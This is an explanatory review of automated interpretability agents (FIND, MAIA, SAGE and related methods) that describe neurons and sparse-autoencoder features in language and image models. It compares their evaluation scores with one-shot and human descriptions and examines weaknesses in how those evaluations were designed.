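| Relation | a country's name becomes its capital | "undefined" for every country in one region |

The entity functions are the most like neurons, because they take text and return a single number. Behind each one is Vicuna-13B, a small open language model, with an instruction to answer 1 if a word relates to the chosen topic and 0 if it doesn't. The function returns

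s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had linked to a topic scored 0.85 on average, and words from other topics scored 0.08, so the functions mostly behave as intended.

The agent can't see any of this. Its one command runs the function on inputs it chooses and returns the outputs. In one published run, GPT-4 investigated an entity function for road transport. It began with six everyday words, and "car" scored 0.98 while "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree" and "house" scored close to zero. In the next batch, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost nothing. GPT-4 then tried more vehicles, and "bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost nothing. After a last batch, in which "motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "helicopter" and "submarine" near zero, it concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

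That description is close but too broad. Trains are ground transport, but the agent had already measured a low score for "train", an informative result that it failed to use.

### Experiments with and without examples

Schwettmann and colleagues scored the written descriptions with a multiple-choice test. A version of Vicuna trained for the task reads the description and picks which of three inputs, or input-output pairs, belongs to the function. The other two come from different functions. Each function gets ten questions, and guessing would be right a third of the time. A description such as "ground transportation" would probably do well because the wrong options are usually about something unrelated, so the test is lenient in the same way as a detection test with randomly chosen passages.

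The team compared three conditions. In the first, the agent received no examples and chose all its own inputs. In the second, the same language model received ten fixed examples, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and wrote a description without running experiments. In the third, the agent received the ten examples and could then run experiments.

| Evidence | GPT-4, entities | GPT-4, relations | GPT-3.5, entities | GPT-3.5, relations |
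|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Fixed examples only | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Examples, then experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

An agent without examples did much worse on entities than a model that had examples but ran no experiments. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to narrow searching. The agents tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function for *The New York Times* or for spiders. An agent has little information to guide its search until some input produces a high score.

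The bottom two rows show that once GPT-4 had examples, experiments added nothing on entities and 18 points on relations. One plausible reason is that two related words are almost enough to identify a topic, whereas a couple of countries and their capitals can't show that the function fails for South America. An agent can discover that by testing Peru. If that is right, experiments help most where a function has exceptions that the examples don't cover.

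The examples were also unusually good because they came from lists people had written for each function. An explainer of a real neuron gets top-activating examples instead, and nobody has checked that those represent the right concept.

### Details the agent missed

Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It did worst when it had to be exact. The code it wrote to reproduce numeric and string functions worked for only 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its written descriptions of string functions scored 0.82 on the multiple-choice test, so it often got the general idea right but part of the procedure wrong.

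The agent could also miss a small region where a function behaves differently. Some numeric functions return random values on an interval only 5 to 20 units long, within a test range from −128 to 128. An agent that samples widely spaced points can miss the interval, and its results will then contain no sign of it.

Better sampling doesn't always solve the problem. In another published run, the function stays at 9.7, drops steeply at around x = 5.7, and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 found that the two ends differed and tested every whole number from −50 to 50. The function returned 8.05 at x = 5 and 3.81 at x = 6. GPT-4 still wrote that the drop happened between −6 and 0, and it reported noise in a function that had none.

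The agent's code would probably have counted as a success despite this mistake. For numeric functions, FIND divides the average squared error of the agent's code by the average squared value of the true function, and counts any result below 0.1 as a success. The misplaced drop affects only a small part of the range, so the result for this code is about 0.04. Success rates can therefore include descriptions with clear local errors.

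Llama 2, a weaker open model from Meta, often made up the function's output instead of running the function. Its dialogues averaged 1.4 exchanges with the function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4, and as an agent it often scored no better than chance.

### MAIA's tools

MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) applied the same approach to real neurons. CSAIL is the university's computer science and AI laboratory, and the agent's name is usually shortened to MAIA. It uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and gives it several tools:

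- *Top images*: a search of ImageNet for the 15 photographs on which the neuron's activation is highest. The tool darkens everything except the regions that activate the neuron.
- *Image generation*: a program, Stable Diffusion, that makes new pictures from a written prompt.
- *Image editing*: a program that changes one thing in a picture and leaves the rest roughly as it was.
- *Measurement*: the neuron's activation on any image, with a map of where in the image it occurs.
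- *Outside description*: a separate copy of GPT-4V that describes the active regions without knowing MAIA's hypotheses.

At each step, MAIA writes a short Python program that combines these tools. The software runs the program and returns the pictures and measurements, which MAIA uses to revise its list of hypotheses.

MAIA starts from top images, so it usually has some strongly activating inputs from the beginning. This addresses the main weakness of the FIND agent, and the FIND comparison suggests that having such inputs at the start matters a lot.

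MAIA's published experiments include a test of bow ties on a pet and on a child. In a hypothetical run based on that test, the top images for a neuron all show dogs wearing bow ties, so the neuron might respond to dogs, to bow ties, or to dressed-up pets. MAIA generates images of a child in a bow tie and a dog without one. The neuron activates strongly on the child and hardly at all on the dog. MAIA then edits the picture of the child to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, and the activation drops. It might next try a necktie and a ribbon to find out how specific the neuron is. It would then return a description and a short label, such as "bow ties".

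The two pictures are nearly the same apart from the bow tie, so the change in activation probably comes from the bow tie. A search through existing photographs usually can't isolate a single difference like this. The comparison depends on the editing program making the change MAIA asks for, which it often didn't when the change was unusual, such as replacing a person with a vase.

### MAIA against MILAN and human experts

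The main comparison was with MILAN, a 2022 captioning model from an overlapping team. MILAN was trained on human-written descriptions of features in image models. It captions a neuron's top images in one pass and runs no experiments.

The team tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of the image models ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools as MAIA. They typically ran seven experiments per neuron, but up to 39 for the difficult ones.

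The test resembles the generation score. GPT-4 read each description and wrote prompts for seven pictures that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. With three descriptions per neuron, this gave 42 prompts for each neuron. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. The team generated the pictures and measured the neuron's activation on them. If a description is good, the neuron should activate strongly on the pictures from the best-fitting prompts and weakly on those from the worst-fitting ones.

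The table gives the average activation on matching pictures, followed by the average on non-matching ones.

| Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, third block | 1.28 / 0.72 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| ResNet-152, last block | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
| ResNet-152, all layers | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| CLIP, third block | 2.24 / 1.70 | 2.27 / 1.70 | 2.41 / 1.96 |
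| CLIP, last block | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |
| CLIP, all layers | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

MAIA did better than MILAN on average in both models. On DINO, the average activation on matching pictures was 1.93 for MAIA and 1.03 for MILAN. MAIA scored close to the human experts on CLIP and somewhat below them on ResNet-152.

Nearly all of MAIA's advantage on ResNet-152 came from the last block, as did more than four-fifths of its advantage on CLIP. Neurons in these last blocks tend to respond to objects and other things that are easy to name. In the earlier blocks, the experiments made very little difference. But the experts found much better descriptions in the third block of ResNet-152, which suggests that MAIA could have done better there, although that result comes from only about six neurons.

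Some of the gain over MILAN may have come from the model rather than the experiments, since GPT-4V is far more capable than a small captioner from 2022. The team also tested MAIA with some of its tools removed, using only the quarter of neurons that the experts had described. When MAIA could look at top images but not generate new ones, pictures matching its descriptions of ResNet-152 neurons produced an average activation of 3.53, compared with 3.56 when it could generate images with Stable Diffusion. On CLIP, the figures were 2.34 and 3.62. Experiments probably helped, but how much varied a lot between image models.

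### Image neurons with a known answer

The team also built 85 artificial neurons, for the same reason that FIND used artificial functions. Each runs an object detector and returns a high activation if the detector finds a particular concept. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. The rest respond to one concept only if another is present, such as a dog when there is also a leash.

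Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that better matched the label. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, human experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to human experts' in 53%. MAIA did about as well as the experts in direct comparison.

These neurons are probably easier to describe than real ones, because the team built each from a short name that describes it correctly. The detector can't reproduce a neuron that responds to edges, for example, or to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle tyres. The test shows that MAIA can recover simple concepts and some combinations of them, which is a useful minimum, but it is little evidence of how well MAIA describes neurons with no obvious name.

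Another experiment tested whether MAIA's conclusions were useful beyond describing neurons. The team trained an image classifier on four breeds of dog, where each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background. The classifier partly learned the backgrounds, so its accuracy was 73% when they changed. MAIA tested 50 of the classifier's neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a single breed in any setting. A new classifier that used only those neurons was 84% accurate. Choosing 22 neurons with a standard statistical method on the same data gave 76%, but the method reached 87% when it had data with balanced backgrounds. MAIA's choices were clearly informative, though the experiment didn't compare them with those of a one-shot explainer.

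### How MAIA goes wrong

MAIA sometimes stopped too early. In one run it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more strongly than any of the top images. It then wrote a description specific to that picture, without checking whether the neuron responded to something more general. The team calls this confirmation bias and warns that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples.

The instructions may have made this more likely. Under them, MAIA should update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than those in earlier experiments. This keeps the agent from revising its hypotheses after every weak response, but an image with a moderate activation may not broaden the description, even though it is good evidence that the neuron responds to more than the description covers. The final description is likely to be too narrow, like a one-shot description written from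 the strongest activations.

The other common problem was with the tools. Stable Diffusion, for instance, often gave a property to the wrong object, and a faulty picture could lead MAIA to the wrong conclusion. When the team replaced Stable Diffusion with the newer DALL-E 3, the average activation on matching pictures rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 on CLIP, but fell slightly on DINO.

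### The crowdsourced comparison

MAIA's own evaluation compared it with only one other automatic method. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with several others, using neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 and a late layer of ViT-B-16, another image model. The study measured how well each description predicted a neuron's activation across the whole ImageNet validation set, including images with weak or no activation.

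The measure is the correlation between the neuron's activation on each image and whether the image contains the described concept. Raters saw a phrase such as "ground beetle" and 15 images, without the neuron's activations, and selected the images that contained one. This task is simpler than judging whether a description suits a neuron, and it avoids the common problem of testing descriptions only on the images that activate the neuron most.

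Labelling every image would have cost about $600 for each description. Labelling a small random sample wouldn't work either, because most concepts are rare. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each type of object among 50,000, so a random sample of 90 would usually contain none. Oikarinen and colleagues instead chose images with probability

q(x) ∝ |a(x) · c(x)|

plus a small constant. Here a(x) is the neuron's activation and c(x) is an estimate of whether the concept is present, both measured relative to their averages. The estimate came from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. This picks out the images that affect the correlation most. To avoid biasing the result, the team then gave each image a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in a purely random sample. The method needed about a thirtieth as many labels for the same accuracy.

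The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a lot for rare concepts. Suppose that 1% of images contain the concept and two raters both say that a particular image does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

Even two matching answers do not settle the question, so the team calculated the results in two ways. One starts from the same 1% for every image, as in this example, so the labels depend only on the raters. The other starts from SigLIP's estimate for each image, so the labels also depend on SigLIP.

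The full study covered 100 random neurons from each model and five methods, which gave 1,000 descriptions. Two people rated each of 90 images per description, for 180,000 ratings in total.

| Method | ResNet-50, raters only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, raters only | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
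| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. In this study, it described each neuron with the single concept from a fixed list that best fitted the neuron's full range of activations. CLIP-Dissect, which also needs no agent, relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. INVERT picks from the names of ImageNet's classes. Describe-and-Dissect is the closest to a one-shot explanation because it uses language models to describe the images that most activate each neuron.

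MAIA came third on average, but the bottom three averages are so close that their order isn't very meaningful. It was last on ResNet-50 and third on ViT-B-16. The standard errors were about 0.01 for ResNet-50 and 0.02 for ViT-B-16, so MAIA fairly clearly scored below Linear Explanations, but its gap with CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B-16 could be due to chance.

The comparison between MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect is the most relevant to whether agents explain neurons better than one-shot methods. Describe-and-Dissect, the one-shot method, did better on ResNet-50 and MAIA did better on ViT-B-16, so they were about equal overall. MAIA used GPT-4o, a newer model than its original GPT-4V, while Describe-and-Dissect used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On these neurons, a much stronger model and the ability to experiment brought no consistent improvement.

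All of the scores were low. The best average in any column was 0.24, and a perfect description would get 1. This is partly because a single concept can't describe a polysemantic neuron well. In the team's automatic tests, letting Linear Explanations combine concepts raised its score on ViT-B-16 from 0.30 to 0.35, and it used fewer than two concepts per neuron on average.

### Whether the two evaluations disagree

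MILAN did worse than MAIA in both evaluations. Before recruiting raters, Oikarinen and colleagues compared a larger set of methods automatically, using SigLIP in place of human raters. MAIA scored 0.14 on ResNet-50 and 0.15 on ViT-B-16, while MILAN scored 0.09 and 0.02. They left MILAN out of the human study because of its poor results. Its score on ViT-B-16 may be unfairly low, because MILAN is designed to use a map of activations across the image, and the neurons in the tested layer give only one number per image.

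MAIA can therefore be better than MILAN and still worse than other methods that don't use an agent. The 2024 evaluation didn't include those methods, so it couldn't have shown whether MAIA is worse than them.

The two tests also measure different things. MAIA's own test measures how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron, which is also what the agent tries to maximise as it works. The correlation also depends on all the ordinary photographs that activate the neuron weakly. If a neuron responds strongly to bow ties and moderately to collars, "bow ties" will score very well on generated pictures and less well on the correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as one of two explanations for the language-model methods' weak results, saying that the methods focus on the strongest activations and produce descriptions that are too specific. Their other explanation is that the methods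 are inconsistent, describing some neurons very well and others badly.

The crowdsourced study may have somewhat favoured Linear Explanations, which came first. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to help choose its concepts, and the study used SigLIP to help select the images and, in two of the four columns, to help interpret the ratings. This is less of a concern in the other two columns, which relied on raters alone, and Linear Explanations still came first there, though by smaller margins. Some of the researchers had also helped develop Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, just as MAIA's creators ran the evaluation in which it did well. Crowd workers may also have found it easier to apply a plain label than a detailed description that requires some expertise.

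The result may not carry over to SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues think language-model methods could do better on those, because each feature is more likely to have a single meaning, which would make its strongest activations a better guide to the rest.

### Failed runs and open models

MAIA also sometimes fails to produce a description. When Oikarinen and colleagues ran it on 100 neurons from each model, about 10 of the ResNet-50 runs and 20 of the ViT-B-16 runs ended without one and had to be repeated. The scores include the repeated runs, so they don't reflect these failures. An agent has more steps that can fail than a one-shot pipeline, because it has to write working code several times in a row and then give its answer in the right format.

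The team first tried to run MAIA with three open models of 7 to 19 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 Vision, LLaVA-OneVision and CogVLM2), which would have avoided GPT-4o's fees of roughly $0.65 to $1.16 per neuron. The models failed to write code that would run, lost track of the images when the prompt was long, and accepted only one image at a time. The team suggests that the models' developers had designed them mainly to answer questions about pictures. These results may not hold for larger and newer open models, but they show that a model that can describe an image can't necessarily run experiments on it.

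*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a later agent that builds on MAIA's tools and can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MAIA had to put each experiment inside a single function with a fixed name, but SAIA can write several separate blocks of code and reuse results from earlier experiments.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, first narrow a large SAE dictionary to the few dozen features that a particular classification task needs. They then recommend naming those features with an agent like MAIA, which they consider too expensive to use on the whole dictionary, and they still want a person to check each name.

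## SAGE against Neuronpedia's one-shot descriptions

In the studies of image neurons, the agent and the methods it was compared with ran on different models, which made it hard to separate the benefit of experiments from that of a stronger model. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-5 as the explainer in both SAGE, their agent loop, and Neuronpedia's one-shot method. They compared the descriptions on features from language models, and SAGE scored much higher on generation and somewhat higher on predicting activations.

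Han and colleagues first released this work in November 2025, then published it in March 2026 in the industry track of EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. They make the same claims in both abstracts, including that the gains are significant.

### From "n't" to "can't"

The one-shot description of one feature was contractions ending in "n't", and SAGE's tests narrowed this to "can't". The top-activating passages for such a feature all contain "can't", so both descriptions fit the evidence that a single call receives. Testing the feature on a sentence with "don't" or "won't" would show which description is right, but the top passages include those words only by chance.

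Other one-shot descriptions by GPT-5 contain the same kind of mistake. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-5 described as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A test sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. The paper's own method described the feature as film titles that include the word "Hates", and a sentence listing invented titles of that kind produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had stored for the feature. In both cases GPT-5 named a grammatical category when the feature seems to respond to one member of it.

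SAGE starts from similar evidence, the ten passages with the highest activations. Its opening prompt tells the explainer to look for patterns, paying attention to the tokens that activate the feature most, and to turn those patterns into claims that a test could contradict. The claims should be as specific as "English -tion suffixes"; "English words" would be too vague. The template has room for four hypotheses: a main claim, an alternative, an edge case about what might not activate the feature, and one about a different aspect. At least one must be a negative control, which predicts that some kind of text won't activate the feature.

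The table shows how the loop might handle the "can't" feature. The hypotheses and sentences are invented, but the verdicts follow SAGE's rules.

| Hypothesis | Test text | Activation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions ending in "n't" | "I can't find it. They don't agree." | Strong on "can't", none on "don't" | Refine to "can't" |
| "can't" | "You can't park here." | Strong | Accept |
| Any statement that something is impossible | "She is unable to walk." | None | Refute, so test again |
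| Any statement that something is impossible | "We cannot attend." | None | Reject |
| "can" without a negative has no effect (control) | "She can swim." | None | Accept |

The "refute" verdict gives a hypothesis a second chance, which is useful because a single sentence can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. "Unable to walk" might be an unusual way to express inability. "We cannot attend" is a better test because "cannot" has the same meaning as "can't" and nearly the same spelling. The zero activation on that sentence suggests that the feature depends on the contraction itself.

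Before SAGE writes the final description, another model call reviews all the hypotheses and results for gaps and contradictions. According to the review prompt, two or three tests per hypothesis are enough. A review can lead to up to three more tests per hypothesis, but after three reviews SAGE moves to the final description even if the evidence is incomplete. A final call then merges the accepted hypotheses, which in this example would give something like "the contraction 'can't', but not 'cannot' or other contractions".

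The review prompt also specifies test sentences of only three to ten words. That is long enough to test for "can't", but some features activate only after a paragraph of context. For those, zero activation could mean that the hypothesis is wrong or that the sentence was too short. The refute step doesn't resolve this if the second sentence is just as short.

### What the descriptions look like

Han and colleagues print SAGE's descriptions of seven features. Six are about particular words or parts of words, and most are much more detailed than a typical Neuronpedia entry.

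One feature of Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a two-part description. The first part is lower-case "amnesty", but not "Amnesty International". The second is "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" or "hamster". These words have almost nothing in common except some of their letters. The exclusions presumably come from tests with little or no activation. "Amsterdam" and "hamster" also contain "mst", so without these exclusions a reader might conclude that those letters are enough to activate the feature.

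Other descriptions include how strongly different tokens activate the feature. One describes a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that responds most to "apartheid" or its ending "heid", moderately to "apart", and more when words like "regime" or "policy" are nearby. Another, for a feature in Gemma 2 2B, ranks two-letter word endings, with "UM" and "OM" above "um", and "um" above "AM" and "IM". This detail should help a scorer that has to predict a number for each token.

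The same detail makes the descriptions harder to read. One feature of Gemma 2 9B responds to "expository-definition scaffolding", which apparently means the sentence patterns of encyclopedia entries. The second part of its description says the feature does not respond to certain lists and labels this a negative control. The merging step evidently copied this test result into the description, where it may not help readers who want to know what the feature means.

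One example for Gemma 2 2B is also mislabelled as feature 148,551, although that SAE has only about 16,000 features. The "amnesty" feature printed just before it has the same number, so this is probably a copying mistake. It doesn't affect the scores, but it makes the feature hard to find for anyone checking the example.

### The comparison and its results

The main comparison covers three language models, four layers of each and 10 randomly chosen features per layer, or 120 features in total. Some of these "SAE features", including those from Qwen3 4B, come from transcoders.

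The generation score is the one described earlier, in which a new sentence counts if its activation reaches half of the highest value in the top ten passages. The other measure, which Han and colleagues call predictive accuracy, is a simulation score. The scorer reads the description and a passage that the explainer has not seen, and gives a probability to each activation level from 0 to 10 for every token. The predicted activation is the average of those levels, weighted by probability:

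s = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10)

If the scorer assigns a 60% probability to a token's level being 10 and 40% to it being 0, the prediction is 6. The final score is the average correlation over passages from high, medium and low activation groups.

These are the averages over the 12 combinations of model and layer:

| Measure | Neuronpedia's method | SAGE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
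| Prediction (simulation) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

In the generation test, seven out of ten new sentences failed to activate the feature strongly enough with one-shot descriptions, compared with about four in ten with SAGE. SAGE improved prediction much less, and in one of the 12 combinations it didn't improve it. Prediction had less room to improve, but this doesn't explain most of the difference, since SAGE closed about 41% of the distance to a perfect score on generation and about 19% on prediction.

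The one-shot prediction score of 0.64 is more than twice the median of 0.29 that Paulo and colleagues found for simulation. The two figures come from different features, explainers and scorers, so they don't show that one-shot descriptions have improved that much. The choice of passages could also explain some of the gap, since simulation scores depend on which text the researchers include.

Using GPT-5 for both SAGE and the one-shot descriptions was important because changing the explainer model can affect generation scores almost as much as SAGE did. If SAGE had run on GPT-5 and been compared with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which were written by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, much of its advantage could have come from the model. He et al., whose team shares one member with SAGE's, applied the same generation score to 300 features in each of six layers, two from each of three models.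 The default descriptions averaged 0.27, while GPT-5's one-shot descriptions averaged 0.41. The improvement was about 0.20 on both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and practically zero on Gemma 2 27B.

GPT-5's one-shot scores in that study ranged from 0.19 to 0.54, depending on the layer. The 0.30 that SAGE's competitor received falls within that range, toward the lower end.

### Why generation improved more than prediction

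An agent that writes test sentences and measures activations is already doing something close to the generation test. SAGE keeps a hypothesis mainly when texts written from it produce the expected activations, so the final description has already passed a small version of that test. Held-out passages from a corpus are less like anything the agent works with in its loop.

Suppose a model writes ten sentences for the "can't" feature from the description "contractions ending in 'n't'", and two of them use "can't". The generation score would be 0.20. If the description were "can't", all ten sentences would use it, and the score would be 1.00.

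For the prediction test, suppose there are 20 held-out passages of 50 tokens, each with one "can't", and that five of them also contain one other contraction. Treat each contraction as one token, and the activations and predictions as simply on or off. The broad description leads to perfect predictions in the 15 passages where "can't" is the only contraction. In the other five, the scorer marks one token too many, and the correlation falls to 0.70. The average is

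(15 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.70) / 20 ≈ 0.92

The correct description scores 1.00. The same correction adds 0.80 to the generation score but only 0.08 to the prediction score, because the held-out passages rarely contain the words on which the two descriptions differ. These numbers are invented, but top-and-random samples have the same problem.

The larger gain on generation may still reflect a real improvement. The "n't" description would mislead anyone who wants to know whether "don't" activates the feature, and the generation test detects this error much better than the prediction test does. The overlap between the loop and the test is a problem mainly because the generation score doesn't penalise descriptions that are too narrow.

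Work by He and colleagues provides evidence that selecting for activation can narrow a description. Instead of running an agent, they train a language model, SAEExplainer, to explain features. It takes a feature's direction as input and writes several candidate descriptions. Another model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any text produces. Training then makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. Once trained, SAEExplainer writes a description in a single call, without running experiments. Its descriptions averaged 0.49 on generation in the six layers, compared with 0.41 for GPT-5's one-shot descriptions.

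When He and colleagues increased the number of training candidates per feature from two to ten, the generation score kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at identifying the feature's effect on the model's output. They think a larger pool favours descriptions with very specific triggers, which lose some of the feature's wider meaning. SAGE also keeps or drops hypotheses according to activations, so the same could happen with it. Neither of its two scores would show this loss, because both concern only what activates the feature.

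He and colleagues also used different prompts in training and evaluation for the model that writes test sentences, so that SAEExplainer could not simply adapt to one prompt. This helps, but the task is still the same in training and evaluation.

Some evidence suggests that SAGE's descriptions are not drastically too narrow. The held-out passages include some with medium and low activation, which a description covering only the strongest cases would tend to predict badly. SAGE's prediction scores rose slightly on average. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared SAGE with its own agent on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, using a score that also depends on whether texts just outside the description leave the feature inactive. SAGE scored 78.3%, and the paper's agent scored 91.4%.

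### Sample size and missing controls

With only 10 features per combination of model and layer, a few unusual features can change an average considerably. Han and colleagues list the small sample among the study's limitations and attribute it to limited resources.

The intervals that He and colleagues calculated give a rough idea of the uncertainty. With 300 features, their estimate of a difference in generation scores between two methods had a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points on a 100-point scale. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of features, so the corresponding figures for SAGE's samples would be

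- for 10 features: 4.3 × √(300/10) ≈ 24 points
- for 120 features: 4.3 × √(300/120) ≈ 7 points

The variation between features may differ in SAGE's models, but it is fairly clear that the overall gain of 29 points on generation is much too large to be due to sampling chance. The gain measured in a single layer could easily be 20 points too high or too low, so the results are weak evidence about which models or layers benefit most from experiments.

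SAGE's gain in prediction is small and its exact size is uncertain, but it is probably real. SAGE did better in 11 of the 12 combinations. If the two methods were equally good, each would be about as likely as the other to do better in any given combination, and the probability of SAGE doing better in at least 11 would be 13/4,096, or about 0.3%.

These calculations only address whether the improvement could be due to chance. They don't show which part of SAGE caused it, because SAGE, unlike the one-shot method, considers several hypotheses, runs experiments, reviews the results and writes longer descriptions. The length alone could matter. A note that a feature responds most to "heid" will help a scorer predict activations, and an explainer could get that information from the top passages without any experiment. A fairer comparison would be with a single GPT-5 call given the same passages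 and allowed to write an equally detailed description.

The comparison also lacks a best-of-n control, in which GPT-5 would write several descriptions without running experiments and a scoring program would pick one. Some of SAGE's gain could come from having more attempts, so the benefit of choosing tests based on earlier results remains unknown.

### Four hypotheses or ten

It is also unclear how many hypotheses SAGE started with in the main comparison. Han and colleagues say four in their experimental setup, which matches the four slots in the opening prompt. But when they test starting with 5, 10 or 15, they call 10 the default.

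| Starting hypotheses | Prediction score | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.648 | 26,500 |
| 10 | 0.664 | 26,500 |
| 15 | 0.667 | 31,500 |

The token counts contain another inconsistency. The text describes five hypotheses as the setting that uses the fewest tokens, but gives the same count for five and ten. One of the two figures is probably wrong.

The confusion matters more for reproducing the method than for the prediction result. Going from 5 hypotheses to 15 raised the prediction score by only 0.019, so using four would probably not have scored very differently from using ten. Han and colleagues call the results for 10 and 15 statistically equivalent because they differ by just 0.003, but a small difference doesn't establish equivalence without an estimate of the uncertainty. The test also doesn't cover generation, where SAGE's advantage was largest and a few extra hypotheses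 might matter more.

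## Refining an explanation over several rounds

SAGE outscored one-shot descriptions by the same model, but its results don't show how much the revisions contributed. A revised description can be better than a first draft because the explainer used the test results, or just because it had more attempts, which could also be given to a one-shot explainer.

### Finding evidence against a draft

If every test passage fits the first draft of an explanation, there is no reason to revise it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore look for passages that are more likely to contradict the draft. They note that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. To expose explanations that are too broad, they use close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the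 feature.

Random sentences rarely expose this fault. Suppose a feature responds to a word only in an unusual context, and the word appears in one passage in 1,000. The probability that 100 random inactive passages include the word at least once is about

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

A draft that names the word but omits the context will, nine times out of ten, make no mistakes on those 100 passages. If 10 of the 100 were close negatives containing the word, the draft would be wrong about all 10, and the explainer could use them to work out which contexts to exclude.

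Ma and colleagues also changed the form of the descriptions. Each description is divided into components, and a tree-based procedure refines it over several rounds. Components should make revision easier when a feature has more than one meaning, because a counterexample to one meaning needn't affect the description of another. The tree allows several revisions of the same draft, so a bad revision doesn't end the search.

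Ma and colleagues report that the format and the tree-based explainer improved the explanations, but their abstract gives no figure for the gain and doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. A tree also produces more candidate descriptions than a single call, so some of the improvement could come from having more to choose from. They also report that close negatives exposed biases in existing methods, which suggests that earlier tests with random negatives made some descriptions look better than they were.

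Some of the same researchers later applied this approach to features that seem to represent reasoning. Such a feature might respond only to words that are common in reasoning, such as "therefore". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by inserting tokens into text and by having a language model search for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. An explainer that reads only reasoning passages could easily miss this, because those passages all contain both the words and the reasoning.

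### Features that look uninterpretable

In *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026), a workshop paper, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde suggest that some features look uninterpretable because explainers get only one attempt. They point out that earlier studies usually asked both people and models for an explanation without letting them run experiments. This could help explain why Paulo and colleagues found that people's descriptions scored no better on detection than those of a 70-billion-parameter model, since both had to work from a fixed set of passages.

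The agents in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* form hypotheses, test them on new text, and revise them using the measured activations. On hard-to-interpret SAE features, their explanations had 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than those from existing methods. The agents also explained some features that the researchers had found opaque, including one that activates on tokens representing conceptual parallelism.

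A single call might fail on a feature like that because its top-activating passages could have no words or topic in common. For example, one passage might compare hearts with pumps, and another might compare debt with gravity. An agent could rewrite one of the passages to remove the comparison but keep the same words, then check whether the activation drops.

The 7.7% figure is hard to interpret without the accuracy of the existing methods. With a baseline of 0.60, for example, the agents' accuracy would be 0.68 if the gain is in percentage points, or 0.65 if it is relative. Either would be a useful improvement, but the scorer would still misjudge about a third of the passages, and many of the features would remain poorly explained.

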